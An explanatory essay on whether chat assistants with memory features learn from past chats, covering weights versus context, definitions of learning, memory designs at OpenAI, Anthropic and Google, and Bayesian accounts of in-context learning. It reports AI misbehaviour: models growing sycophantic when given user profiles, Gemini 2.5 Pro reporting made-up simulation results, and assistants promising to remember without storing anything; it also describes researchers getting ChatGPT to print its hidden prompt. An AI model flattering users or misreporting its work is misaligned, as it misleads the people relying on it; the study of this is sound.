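# Does a chatbot that reads a summary of past chats learn from them, or only condition on its prompt?

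## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that compute how probable each possible next word is for any stretch of text. Many of these assistants now carry information from one chat to the next, usually by summarizing a user's past chats and adding the summary to the text the model receives when a new chat opens. This doesn't change the numbers inside the model, so people disagree about whether the assistant has learned anything from its user. The disagreement is partly about how these systems behave and partly about what "learn" should mean.

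An invented example can illustrate both. The secretary of a housing cooperative asks an assistant to draft a notice about a broken boiler. The first draft opens with pleasantries, so the secretary asks the assistant to cut them. The second gives the repair date only in its third paragraph, and the secretary asks for the date at the top. The third is still twice as long as it should be for a notice posted beside a lift. The fourth is right. A week later the secretary opens a new chat and asks for a notice about bicycle storage, and the first draft is short, has no pleasantries, and puts the date at the top.

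Something changed between the first boiler draft and the bicycle draft. But what, and where? The change could sit in the network, in the text that the network received, or in a file that the company keeps between chats. (It could also be luck. Assistants normally pick each word at random according to its probability, so a single good draft proves little. Suppose, then, that the secretary's notices keep coming out this way.)

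### The model as a fixed function

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers set during training. Current models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters. Textbooks divide parameters into weights and biases, but people usually call both "weights", and the difference doesn't matter here. Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but that also matters little here.

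A forward pass runs the input through the network's layers once and produces one prediction, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a short notice takes a few hundred forward passes. The context window is all the text the model can take in when it makes a prediction. It has to hold the company's standing instructions, any stored notes about the user, the chat so far and the part of the reply already written. The prompt is the text actually in the window for a given reply, and users see only some of it.

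One part of the system, the KV cache, does change during a chat. In each layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a "key" and a "value". It processes later tokens by matching them against the keys of earlier tokens and mixing in the corresponding values. The keys and values of old text stay the same when new text arrives, so the software stores them in the cache instead of computing them again. The contents of the cache follow entirely from the weights and the text, so it is not a separate memory of the user. If the company discards the cache and runs the same text through the same model, it gets the same numbers, apart from rounding differences.

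All this fits into one expression,

$$p_\theta(y \mid c, x),$$

the probability that the model gives the reply $y$ to a new request $x$ in a context $c$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Because the model produces the reply token by token, the expression is shorthand for a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid c, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Conditioning means computing an output that depends on $c$ and $x$ while $\theta$ stays fixed.

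Training works on the other symbol. The developer measures the model's error $L$ on some body of text, computes how that error would shift with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Fine-tuning is more of the same, applied to a model that has already gone through its main training.

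No such step takes place in the secretary's chats. The first boiler draft comes from $p_\theta(y \mid c_0, x)$, where $c_0$ holds only the company's instructions. By the fourth draft, the context also includes three rejected drafts and three corrections. A week later, it holds $c_0$ plus a chat-history summary, perhaps with the line "prefers short notices, date first, no pleasantries". The weights $\theta$ are the same throughout. Aalto University's *In-context Learning*, a page from a course on working with language models, also distinguishes an application storing information and including it in later conversations from training the parameters. If the company later trained a model on the secretary's chats, $\theta$ would change, but that would be a separate event.

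In this notation, the context changed, and the change was stored in a file between the two chats. Fixed weights alone don't settle whether this change counts as learning. A program that fits a line to data also has fixed code, yet it can be said to learn from the data.

### Where the phrase "in-context learning" came from

Researchers have for years used the term "in-context learning", which seems to imply that a model can learn from its prompt. The term goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3. At the time, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was to fine-tune it, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the weights unchanged, put a description of the task and some worked examples in the prompt, and had the model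 continue the text. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, enough for about 10 to 100 examples, while today's can hold hundreds of thousands of words. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit.

Brown and colleagues described two loops. In the outer loop, which is training, the model builds a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which runs within the forward pass, it uses those skills to adapt to the task in the prompt or to recognise it. They called the inner loop "in-context learning". When they plotted accuracy against the number of examples, they put "learning" in quotation marks and stressed that the curves involved no updates to the weights. In a footnote, they said their terms were "intended to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns a new task from scratch or only recognises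 a pattern from its training. They suspected that tasks fall on a spectrum between the two. They thought translation must come from training, while unscrambling words or using a made-up word after seeing its definition seemed more like something learned on the spot. They also remarked that even what humans learn from scratch is unclear.

The phrase has since become the usual label for any improvement at a task that comes from examples, corrections or facts in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Its popularity is not evidence about whether such improvement counts as learning. Researchers now use "task recognition" for the recognising end of the spectrum, and the secretary's case is probably near that end. Any large model's training text includes short, plain notices, so the model lacked only the information that this secretary wants them.

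### Three definitions of learning

Learning has no agreed definition. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a list of more than 50 from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. They divide the field between functional definitions, which treat learning as a change in behaviour, and structural ones, which treat it as a change inside the learner. It would be odd to define learning as a change in a network's connection weights, because that would settle the question by definition: the secretary's assistant would have learned nothing. Lövdén and colleagues also warn that a definition of that kind risks being too narrow to work across disciplines. Three other definitions are better supported, and they give different answers in this case.

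**Generalising from examples.** In computer science the classic account is that of Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, who counted a program as learned if the learner had acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. Valiant's learner has to find a rule for telling whether something falls under a concept $f$, say "notices this secretary would accept". It receives examples at random from some source $D$ and produces a rule $g$ of its own. In today's notation, learning requires that

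$$\Pr\big[\,\Pr_{v \sim D}[\,g(v) \neq f(v)\,] \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

This means that the rule is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases from the same source, unless the examples were unusually misleading, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This is why it is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Valiant also required the computation to be feasible, with a running time that grows only polynomially as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ shrink and the concept gets bigger.

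The formula has no term for where the rule is stored or how long it lasts. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that learning from a prompt can qualify as learning for this reason. To test whether the secretary has learned, one would request many more notices and count the rejects.

One complication is the number of examples needed. Valiant illustrated the problem with an urn of marbles. If the urn holds three kinds in unknown proportions, Valiant's bound shows that 106 draws are enough to be 90% sure of having seen kinds that make up at least 90% of the marbles. Fewer might be enough, but a learner starting from nothing would be unlikely to manage with three. If three corrections are enough for the secretary, training had presumably already supplied most of what the assistant needed.

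The other, more awkward complication is that Valiant did not allow the teacher to communicate the program "instruction by instruction", since that would be programming, and "put the date at the top" comes close to such an instruction. The case would fit better if the secretary had silently rewritten each draft and left the assistant to work out what the rewrites had in common. Even then, the assistant would have worked out the rule in last week's chat. The summary contains the finished rule, so the model only has to follow it in the new chat. Valiant did allow that many ordinary ways of learning combine being programmed with learning without being programmed, which is probably the fairest description of this case.

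*What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) gives a psychological definition that is easier to satisfy. It defines learning as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, so jumping at a loud bang is not learning. "Results from" means only that the behaviour depends on the regularity, which may lie well in the past. The paper's example is the grip reflex of newborn babies, which fades with age. This is learning if the reflex fades because things have repeatedly touched the baby's palm, but not if it would have faded anyway as the brain matured. An experimenter could in principle test this by varying how often the palm is touched. *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2023) later extended the definition beyond organisms.

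The corresponding experiment on the assistant is easy. An experimenter sets up two new accounts, gives one the three corrections and the other three neutral replies, and a week later asks for the bicycle notice on both. If the assistant writes in the secretary's style only on the corrected account, the corrections caused the change and the assistant has learned, even though the effect passed through a text file.

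It matters which system we mean. The product as a whole went through three rounds of draft and correction. The model in the new chat receives one note at one moment, which seems closer to the loud bang. But De Houwer and colleagues count several stimuli at a single moment as a regularity, so a note with three preferences in it might qualify.

One of their reasons for looking at behaviour is also weaker for language models than for animals. They object to defining learning as an inner change because nobody knows exactly what changes inside an organism or how to detect it. An engineer can compare a language model's weights before and after it reads a summary, and would find them identical.

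**A lasting change in the learner.** Research on teaching and training needs a stricter notion of learning, because people often improve during practice and then lose the improvement. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reserve "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer to new situations. They use "performance" for the temporary ups and downs that an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Learning can also occur without any improvement in performance. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that never found food at the end kept making many errors. Another group found no food until day 11, and until then did no better. Once food appeared, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food from the start, because they had already been learning the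 maze.

By this standard, the fourth boiler draft is performance and gives little evidence of learning. The bicycle notice looks like better evidence because it came a week later and covered a different subject, which is roughly how a psychologist would test for retention and transfer. But a psychologist giving such a test assumes that learners bring nothing to it except what they have retained. If a student takes the delayed test with last week's notes on the desk, the result mainly reflects how good the notes are.

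One test is to delete the summary and ask for another notice. The weights are the same as before the secretary complained, and the context is back to $c_0$, so the pleasantries should return. The model has then not shown durable learning, which is a change from experience that remains after the text recording the experience is gone. It is harder to say whether the product has, because it may keep the summary for years if nobody deletes it, and Soderstrom and Bjork were writing about learners whose memories are stored inside them.

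## How chat products carry one conversation into the next

In a product that summarises past chats, a background process usually writes the summary that makes the bicycle notice come out right. Some time after the secretary stops typing, the process reads the transcript and any summary the account already has, then writes a new summary that replaces the old one. When the secretary opens another chat, the software puts the new summary into the prompt ahead of the first request, and the model computes its reply from all of that text.

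If $h_t$ is the transcript of a user's $t$-th chat and $s_t$ is the summary afterwards, the rewriting step is

$$s_t = g(s_{t-1}, h_t),$$

and the reply to the next request $x$ comes from $p_\theta(y \mid c_0, s_t, x)$. The function $g$ is typically a language model too, working under an instruction to pick out what matters about the user, and its weights are as fixed as $\theta$. Everything particular to the secretary sits in $s_t$. The boiler chat can affect the bicycle chat only through it, so whatever $g$ leaves out doesn't arrive.

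Companies disclose little about how their own version of $g$ works, but researchers have built simple ones. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to read a user's chats 5,000 tokens at a time and extend a profile of the user as it went. Products also vary in when they update the summary. An older version of Claude's memory, which Anthropic still offers to some business customers, rewrites it every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A secretary who corrected Claude under that version at noon and opened a new chat at one might well get the pleasantries back, unless the secretary had explicitly told Claude to remember the correction.

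The carried material is ordinary text, as the import features show. Google's *Make the switch* offers people who are leaving another assistant a prompt to paste into it. The old assistant writes a summary of the user's preferences, and the user pastes that into Gemini. No part of the old network moves. Gemini has different weights and never took part in the boiler chat, yet it could write the bicycle notice correctly from the same line about short notices with the date first. When Anthropic replaced its memory system in 2026, users who found gaps could likewise export their old memory and paste it back in.

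### ChatGPT's memory, from notes to Dreaming

ChatGPT has had three memory systems. OpenAI began testing the first in February 2024 and dates its launch to April of that year. It stored single notes about the user, called saved memories. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card design with a jellyfish in a party hat.

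In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) published the instruction behind the feature. OpenAI had given the model a tool named "bio". A tool is software outside the network that runs when the model writes a message in a set form. To use this one, the model only had to address a message to "bio" and write down the fact. The instruction included the sentence "The information will appear in the model set context below in future conversations." So the model wrote the note during the chat, the software added it to a list, and later prompts included that list. In September 2024 OpenAI added a notice that appears whenever the list changes.

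OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares the saved-memory system to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The model tended to write a note only after a strong cue, such as an explicit "remember", and its notes went out of date.

In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on past chats as well as the notes. OpenAI described the new material as "insights" from chat history and later named the method "dreaming". A background process goes through a user's conversations and, without being asked, writes up what seems worth keeping. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025. OpenAI kept the notes because dreaming wasn't yet good enough to work alone.

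The third system, Dreaming V3, came out on 4 June 2026 and no longer needs the notes. Users can read and correct a page that summarises what it has gathered. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which is why they could have it at all. The system also revises its text as time passes. A line about going to Singapore in July becomes a line about having gone there in July 2026. The user needn't have mentioned coming home, so the rewriting step must take the date as an input too:

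$$s_t = g(s_{t-1}, h_t, d_t).$$

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current. To test whether it carries facts forward, testers use prompts that ChatGPT can't answer well without knowing something about the user. In OpenAI's illustration, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT gives a general shopping guide without memory, but with it names the diver's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a particular trigger. To test whether it follows preferences, testers check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas is offered meat. To test whether it stays current, they use questions whose right answer has changed since the user last spoke.

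OpenAI reports improvement on all three and calls the gain on the third substantial. The company is evaluating its own product with tests it designed. Some of the improvement over the three years may also come from better underlying models, unless the same model answered throughout. Still, the results are believable. They measure whether the right text reached the prompt and whether the model used it.

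### What outsiders found in the prompt

OpenAI's announcements describe a background process and its purpose, but not the text the process produces. Most public knowledge of that text comes from users who asked ChatGPT to print its prompt.

The most detailed attempt to find out what ChatGPT carries over from past chats is Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger worked mainly with o3, then one of ChatGPT's models, and checked the findings on two accounts. The saved memories came first, each with a date, followed by lists of the user's preferences for replies, topics from earlier conversations, and facts such as the user's name, city and profession. Many entries ended with a confidence label, which was always "high". Next came about 40 recent chats, each with a time, a short title and everything the user had typed, but none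 of ChatGPT's replies. The last part held account and device details, including screen size.

Rehberger expected ChatGPT to use some kind of search engine, and tested this by asking three times about distinctive conversations from about a year earlier. ChatGPT had no information about them. Rehberger concluded that the 2025 system did not look anything up. It kept a profile and put it, along with the latest chats, in front of every new conversation.

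How far can we trust this? A model that prints its prompt is still generating text, and can generate things that aren't there. One of Rehberger's printouts mentioned "3 memory-wipe events", which had never happened. Rehberger thinks the model pieced them together from recent chats about memory. Entries from one part of the prompt sometimes turned up in another. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, got a printout with the same headings, but that is weaker support than it looks, because the request Willison used had named the headings. The contents are more persuasive. They included Willison's work on database performance, a recipe for prickly pear syrup, and a comparison of the emissions from training a language model with those from sending an orchestra on tour. A model couldn't have guessed all that about a stranger. (In principle it could have known some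 of it from Willison's public writing, but hardly the average length of Willison's messages.)

The general picture is probably right for the spring of 2025, though not in every detail, and it may not describe the present product. OpenAI explains on its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every response but "looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response". This suggests that it looks some things up in addition to using the summary.

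### Searching old chats instead

A product can also leave the old transcripts alone until someone needs them. Suppose $H$ is the store of past chats and $r(x, H)$ is whatever a search of that store returns for the request $x$. The reply then comes from

$$p_\theta(y \mid c_0, x, r(x, H)).$$

A summary gives the model the same text about the user for every request, whereas search selects text based on the request. Engineers call this use of search retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

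Paying Claude users have this kind of search. They can ask what they discussed about a subject, or ask to resume a project, and the software finds the relevant passages. The search appears as a step in the chat, and Claude's replies link to the earlier chats they draw on. Willison preferred this design to ChatGPT's because it shows when old material enters the prompt. Gemini's feature worked in much the same way at first. Citron (2025) announced it for Google in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, where the typical uses were asking about something already discussed and requesting a summary of an earlier conversation.

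With a summary, the first bicycle draft is short without the secretary having to ask, whereas with search the secretary would probably have to write "do it like the boiler notice". But the model would then receive the four drafts and three corrections themselves, and would have to work out from them what the secretary wants. That is closer to learning from examples, in Valiant's sense, than following the finished rule in a summary.

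Few products now rely on one method. Claude has a memory that works in every chat as well as the search. Google now has a Memory setting that generates "personalised insights" from past chats, and some users can read and edit a summary of them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The companies have not settled on one design either. OpenAI went from notes written during the chat to a summary written in the background. Anthropic went the other way, from summarising conversations once a day to saving separate topics as the user types, so a deadline changed in one chat is already correct in the next.

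These choices affect what remains when a user deletes a chat. In Claude's older system, deleting a chat also removed its contribution to the summary. In the current one, the saved topics stay until the user deletes them separately, as ChatGPT's saved memories do. In Gemini, the user deletes the chat to stop its use for personalisation. If a person deletes the boiler chat and still gets short notices, the cause is more likely to be a note elsewhere in the account than a trace of the chat in the network.

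### How chats can reach the weights

A company can collect conversations from many users and train a later model on them, so a user's chats can affect the weights, but this has little to do with memory features. A summary changes the context for one user within a day or sooner, while training changes $\theta$ for everyone, and only when the company puts the newly trained model into service.

OpenAI's setting for this on personal accounts is called "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information, so the note about the secretary's taste in notices could become training text. By default, the company doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. Google's corresponding setting is called "Keep activity". While it is on, Google uses chats to improve its services, including by training its models, and human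 reviewers read some of them. The reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. Google unlinks chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

That last step shows how the two routes differ. If thousands of people complain about wordy notices, training might make the next model's notices shorter for everyone. Training isn't meant to teach the model that one secretary dislikes pleasantries, and a chat with no name attached would be a poor way to teach it that.

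Training is also slow. The prompt that Rehberger printed listed the model's knowledge cutoff, roughly the date at which its training text ends, as June 2024 and the current date as 30 April 2025. The chats in the "recent" part of the prompt were therefore about ten months too late for that training. A company can fine-tune a model after its cutoff, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing so for individual accounts. When such a model mentions last week's conversation, the information almost certainly comes from the prompt.

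On ChatGPT, users can set memory and training independently. With memory on and training off, new chats still receive summaries of earlier ones, but no future model trains on those chats. With memory off and training on, the next chat starts from nothing, although the old ones may affect a later model. Google's settings are less separate. Gemini's Memory draws on the chats saved in the user's activity, and turning Keep activity off stops new chats from being saved there, so it should keep those chats out of both memory and training. However, if the user sends feedback, Google may use it for training, along with up to 24 hours of the surrounding conversation.

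A user can delete a summary with a click but can't remove a chat from a model already trained on it. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

### What memory looks like from the outside

Users see none of this machinery. They see replies, and have to guess what lies behind them.

Soon after the April 2025 change, Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but also a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which Willison hadn't requested. When Willison asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the photograph's setting and that Willison had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. The profile Willison later extracted listed the town as Willison's home, along with a particular fondness for pelicans.

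ChatGPT's own explanation is weak evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. The line in the profile is better evidence, because it shows that the town's name was probably in the prompt when ChatGPT made the picture. To be certain, Willison would have had to repeat the request several times with memory on and off. In a second incident, Willison was testing how well o3 could work out where a photograph was taken. Willison used one from the neighbourhood, then realised that the model could get the town from earlier chats, and had to start the whole test again.

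Willison had once written a post to correct people who thought ChatGPT remembered everything they typed. Willison conceded that the new feature made that correction out of date for paying users. That belief was now roughly true of the product, though the neural network itself still did not remember what users typed.

Memory can also mislead when it works as designed, because a fact that was accurate when the system recorded it can go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flew home to California, and later asked for takeaway that was still open. The assistant listed places in Singapore, where it was 5:19 in the morning. Dreaming V3 should reduce this sort of error by rewriting the stored line once the trip is over.

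An assistant can also promise to remember something and store nothing. The tool that Willison described saved a note only if the model addressed a message to "bio". The words "I'll remember that" belong to the separate reply, and the model can write either without the other. The notice that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 is therefore better evidence that something was stored than the promise is. Nothing the user says in a temporary chat creates a memory, whatever the assistant replies. Claude's memory also excludes some things, including financial account numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks to save them, though Anthropic has designed Claude to tell the user so.

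Asking the assistant what it remembers helps only partly, because the answer may be less clear than the list in the settings, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's memory explained*. OpenAI warns that the memory summary in the settings leaves things out, and that the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Google says in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that Gemini sometimes displays the label for saved information by mistake.

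The companies' wording adds to the impression of a mind that grows. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that memory could "learn your style and preferences", and in 2026 that dreaming lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations". Google says Gemini refers to past chats "to learn your preferences". Anthropic's help page doesn't use the verb, but describes a "knowledgeable collaborator that builds understanding over time". None of this is false by De Houwer and colleagues' definition of learning. But the companies use other words, such as "train" and "improve our models", when they explain what happens to the weights. A reader who misses the difference could easily conclude that the network itself changes with every chat.

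### When a profile makes the model more agreeable

A profile can change replies in ways the user didn't ask for. Jain and colleagues measured one such side effect, sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery.

They recruited 38 students at American colleges, who used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual one. On average, each student sent 90 queries and built up about 34,000 tokens of conversation. The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student might have told them, and gave them to five models.

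Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile made from those conversations. As a control, it also answered after synthetic chats of the same length that held no information about the student. GPT-4o judged every reply, counting it as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human readers on 81.5% of a sample of 300 replies.

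| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

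The changes are regression estimates in percentage points. By these estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the user's side in about 30% of cases without a profile to read and roughly 75% with one.

The profile increased agreement more than the conversations behind it did, which is odd because it can't contain more information about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect this was due to the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply, which may make a model more agreeable. Another of their results fits this explanation. They asked the students how accurately Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini could describe their personalities, and the models that described a student more accurately were not significantly more sycophantic towards that student. One could test the explanation by giving the model someone else's profile with the same instruction. If agreement rose just as much, the information about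 the user would hardly matter.

The synthetic chats also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, so some of the change comes from having a lot of text in the prompt, whoever wrote it. In the experiment with two accounts, the neutral chats should therefore be about as long as the ones with the corrections. Otherwise, a difference between the accounts might only reflect prompt length.

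The researchers made the profiles themselves because the companies don't offer their own memory features through the interface that researchers use. ChatGPT's or Gemini's profiles may behave better or worse. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers left those out. All five models date from 2025. The newest, GPT 5.1, showed no significant effect, but one model is too few to tell whether the problem is going away.

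In the half of the study on politics, the students read short explanations of policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, and rated on a four-point scale how well each matched their own views. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini were tested, without memory profiles, and they wrote some explanations with the students' conversations in the prompt and some without. Including the conversations made no significant difference overall. But where a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved towards that student's views by a quarter to half a point, compared with cases where it could infer nothing. The models were responding to what the conversations revealed about the person, which they apparently didn't do in the quarrels.

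## The view that adapting to context is learning

People who think the secretary's assistant learned something agree that its weights stayed the same, but they hold that a system can learn by changing in other ways. In their view, a model that writes better notices after three corrections has learned. They argue from the mathematical definition of learning, the theory of how evidence should change belief, and the arithmetic inside the network.

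### Low error on new cases

Under Valiant's definition, a learner has learned a concept $f$ if it produces a rule $g$ that will probably make few mistakes on new cases. A language model with examples in its prompt produces such a rule, de Wynter argues. Suppose the prompt holds an instruction $q$, some drafts $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and the secretary's verdict $f(v_i)$ on each, with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The model's guess about a new draft $v$ is then

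$$g(v) = \arg\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \; p_\theta\big(y \mid q, (v_1, f(v_1)), \dots, (v_k, f(v_k)), v\big).$$

This is a rule in the required sense, since it gives an answer for every $v$. It consists of the fixed network and the examples, not a separately written program, so changing the examples changes $g$ even though $\theta$ stays the same. If $g$ keeps its errors within the bound, the model has learned $f$ from its prompt. De Wynter's test is harder than Valiant's in one respect, because the errors must stay low even when the new cases come from a different source than the examples.

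Some long-established machine-learning methods also lose their rule when their examples are removed. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier, for instance, stores its examples and classifies a new case by a majority vote among the few most similar ones. It has no weights to adjust, and without its examples it can't classify anything. Textbooks still count it as a learning algorithm, and de Wynter used it as one of the conventional methods to compare language models with.

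The argument also helps with the worry that the secretary was programming the assistant and not teaching it. If the instruction and the examples $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are independent pieces of evidence about the right answer $y$, then

$$p(y \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_k) \;\propto\; p(y)\, p(q \mid y) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(e_i \mid y).$$

The instruction supplies one factor regardless of the number of examples $k$, so its share of the evidence shrinks as $k$ grows. A model with a hundred accepted and rejected drafts in its prompt would rely mostly on the drafts. The secretary gave three corrections, all phrased as orders, so much of the evidence here still comes from instructions.

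The argument's weak point is its choice of definition. De Wynter also discusses theories from psychology and education, but leaves out those that require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it after an arbitrary time, because in-context learning doesn't do this. Anyone who thinks retention is part of learning, as Soderstrom and Bjork do, will reject the definition. The definition also establishes only that prompted models can count as learners. Whether a model learns a given task has to be tested, and after running experiments, de Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

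### Conditioning on evidence

Going by Valiant's urn, three examples are too few for a learner that starts from nothing, but they can be enough for one that starts with expectations. The standard theory of such learners is Bayesian. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened. Statisticians call this conditioning on the evidence. So a Bayesian can answer the objection that a chatbot "only conditions on its prompt" by saying that conditioning is how an ideal reasoner learns.

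To apply this to a language model, suppose that every text comes from some hidden task $z$, such as writing a formal notice or writing a terse one. The probability of a reply is then a sum over the tasks:

$$p(y \mid c, x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid c).$$

This assumes that the context affects the output only by providing information about the task, and that the request alone provides none. The weights fix what each task looks like and how common it is. The context shifts the task probabilities $p(z \mid c)$. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same idea to large language models, treating their output as inference over hidden concepts.

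Suppose there are just two possible tasks, writing for a user who wants terse prose and writing for one who doesn't. Before the secretary has made any corrections, the probability that they want terse prose is 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9. If each correction is four times as likely to come from a user who wants terse prose as from one who doesn't, each correction multiplies the odds by four.

| Corrections so far | Odds that the user wants terse prose | Probability |
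|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 |

The last figure is $64/(64+9)$. If the assistant writes a short draft 95% of the time for the terse task and 20% for the other, the chance that its next draft is short rises from about 28% to 86%. The figures are invented, but they show how a few remarks can greatly change behaviour when training has already supplied the options. The calculation also treats the three corrections as independent. If they all came from one bad mood, the second and third should count for less.

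The numbers that describe the reasoner, 0.1 and the factor of four, correspond to the weights, and they stayed the same throughout. Yet most people would say that a human secretary's new colleague who reasoned this way had learned what the secretary wanted.

The colleague and the model differ, though, in what they keep. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner can reach 0.88 by updating after every correction and carrying the result forward, or by starting from 0.1 and working through the whole record each time. Both methods multiply the same odds, so they give the same answer. But the colleague, who carries the result forward, can throw the record away and keep the probability of 0.88, while the model has to read the record again and without it goes back to 0.1. A chat-history summary makes up for this by putting the conclusion into words. In the Bayesian account, a plain statement of the task is very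 strong evidence about $z$, so one line about short notices can be as informative as three corrections.

The idea that language models infer the task from their prompt goes back to Xie and colleagues (2022; explained for a wider audience in a Stanford AI Lab post). Documents usually keep to one subject and format, so a network that predicts the next word well has to infer both. It can use the same ability to infer the task from a prompt full of examples. Xie and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that the predictions become correct as examples accumulate, provided the examples' signal about the task outweighs the noise from joining unrelated texts. They also trained networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts, and these networks showed in-context learning. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary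 language.

A later theoretical result fits the learning view well. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error on a prompted task in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

The Bayes gap is how far the trained model falls short of the best possible predictor, and better training can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that would remain even for that predictor. It doesn't depend on the model and shrinks only as the context grows. In the secretary's case, more training on other people's notices wouldn't reveal what this person likes, so that information has to come from the chat.

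Tests on models trained on ordinary text have had mixed results. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open language models, without fine-tuning them, long strings of symbols from hidden Markov models. Each hidden Markov model is a small random machine that moves among four unseen states and emits a symbol at every step. As the strings grew to about 4,000 symbols, the language models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal Bayesian predictor given an exact description of the machine.

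Models do less well when they have to state their beliefs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented proteins with made-up names so that models couldn't know about them from training. Each model received starting probabilities for eight classes of protein, a full description of how six experiments worked, and the results so far. It had to state the updated probabilities and choose the next experiment. By the end, models that answered directly put, on average, over 30 percentage points less probability on the right class than an ideal Bayesian agent did. When three newer models could write out their reasoning first, their answers were almost exact, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, did as well as the ideal agent throughout.

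In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and reported made-up results. When given a tool for running Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

That is impressive, but it may not be the kind of updating that the Bayesian account describes. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and works through the numbers is using the rule as a student would. In the Bayesian account, the evidence is supposed to shift the probabilities of the next word during the forward pass, without any explicit calculation. Filbry and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt, whereas an ideal Bayesian would reach 0.88 regardless of the order of the secretary's three complaints.

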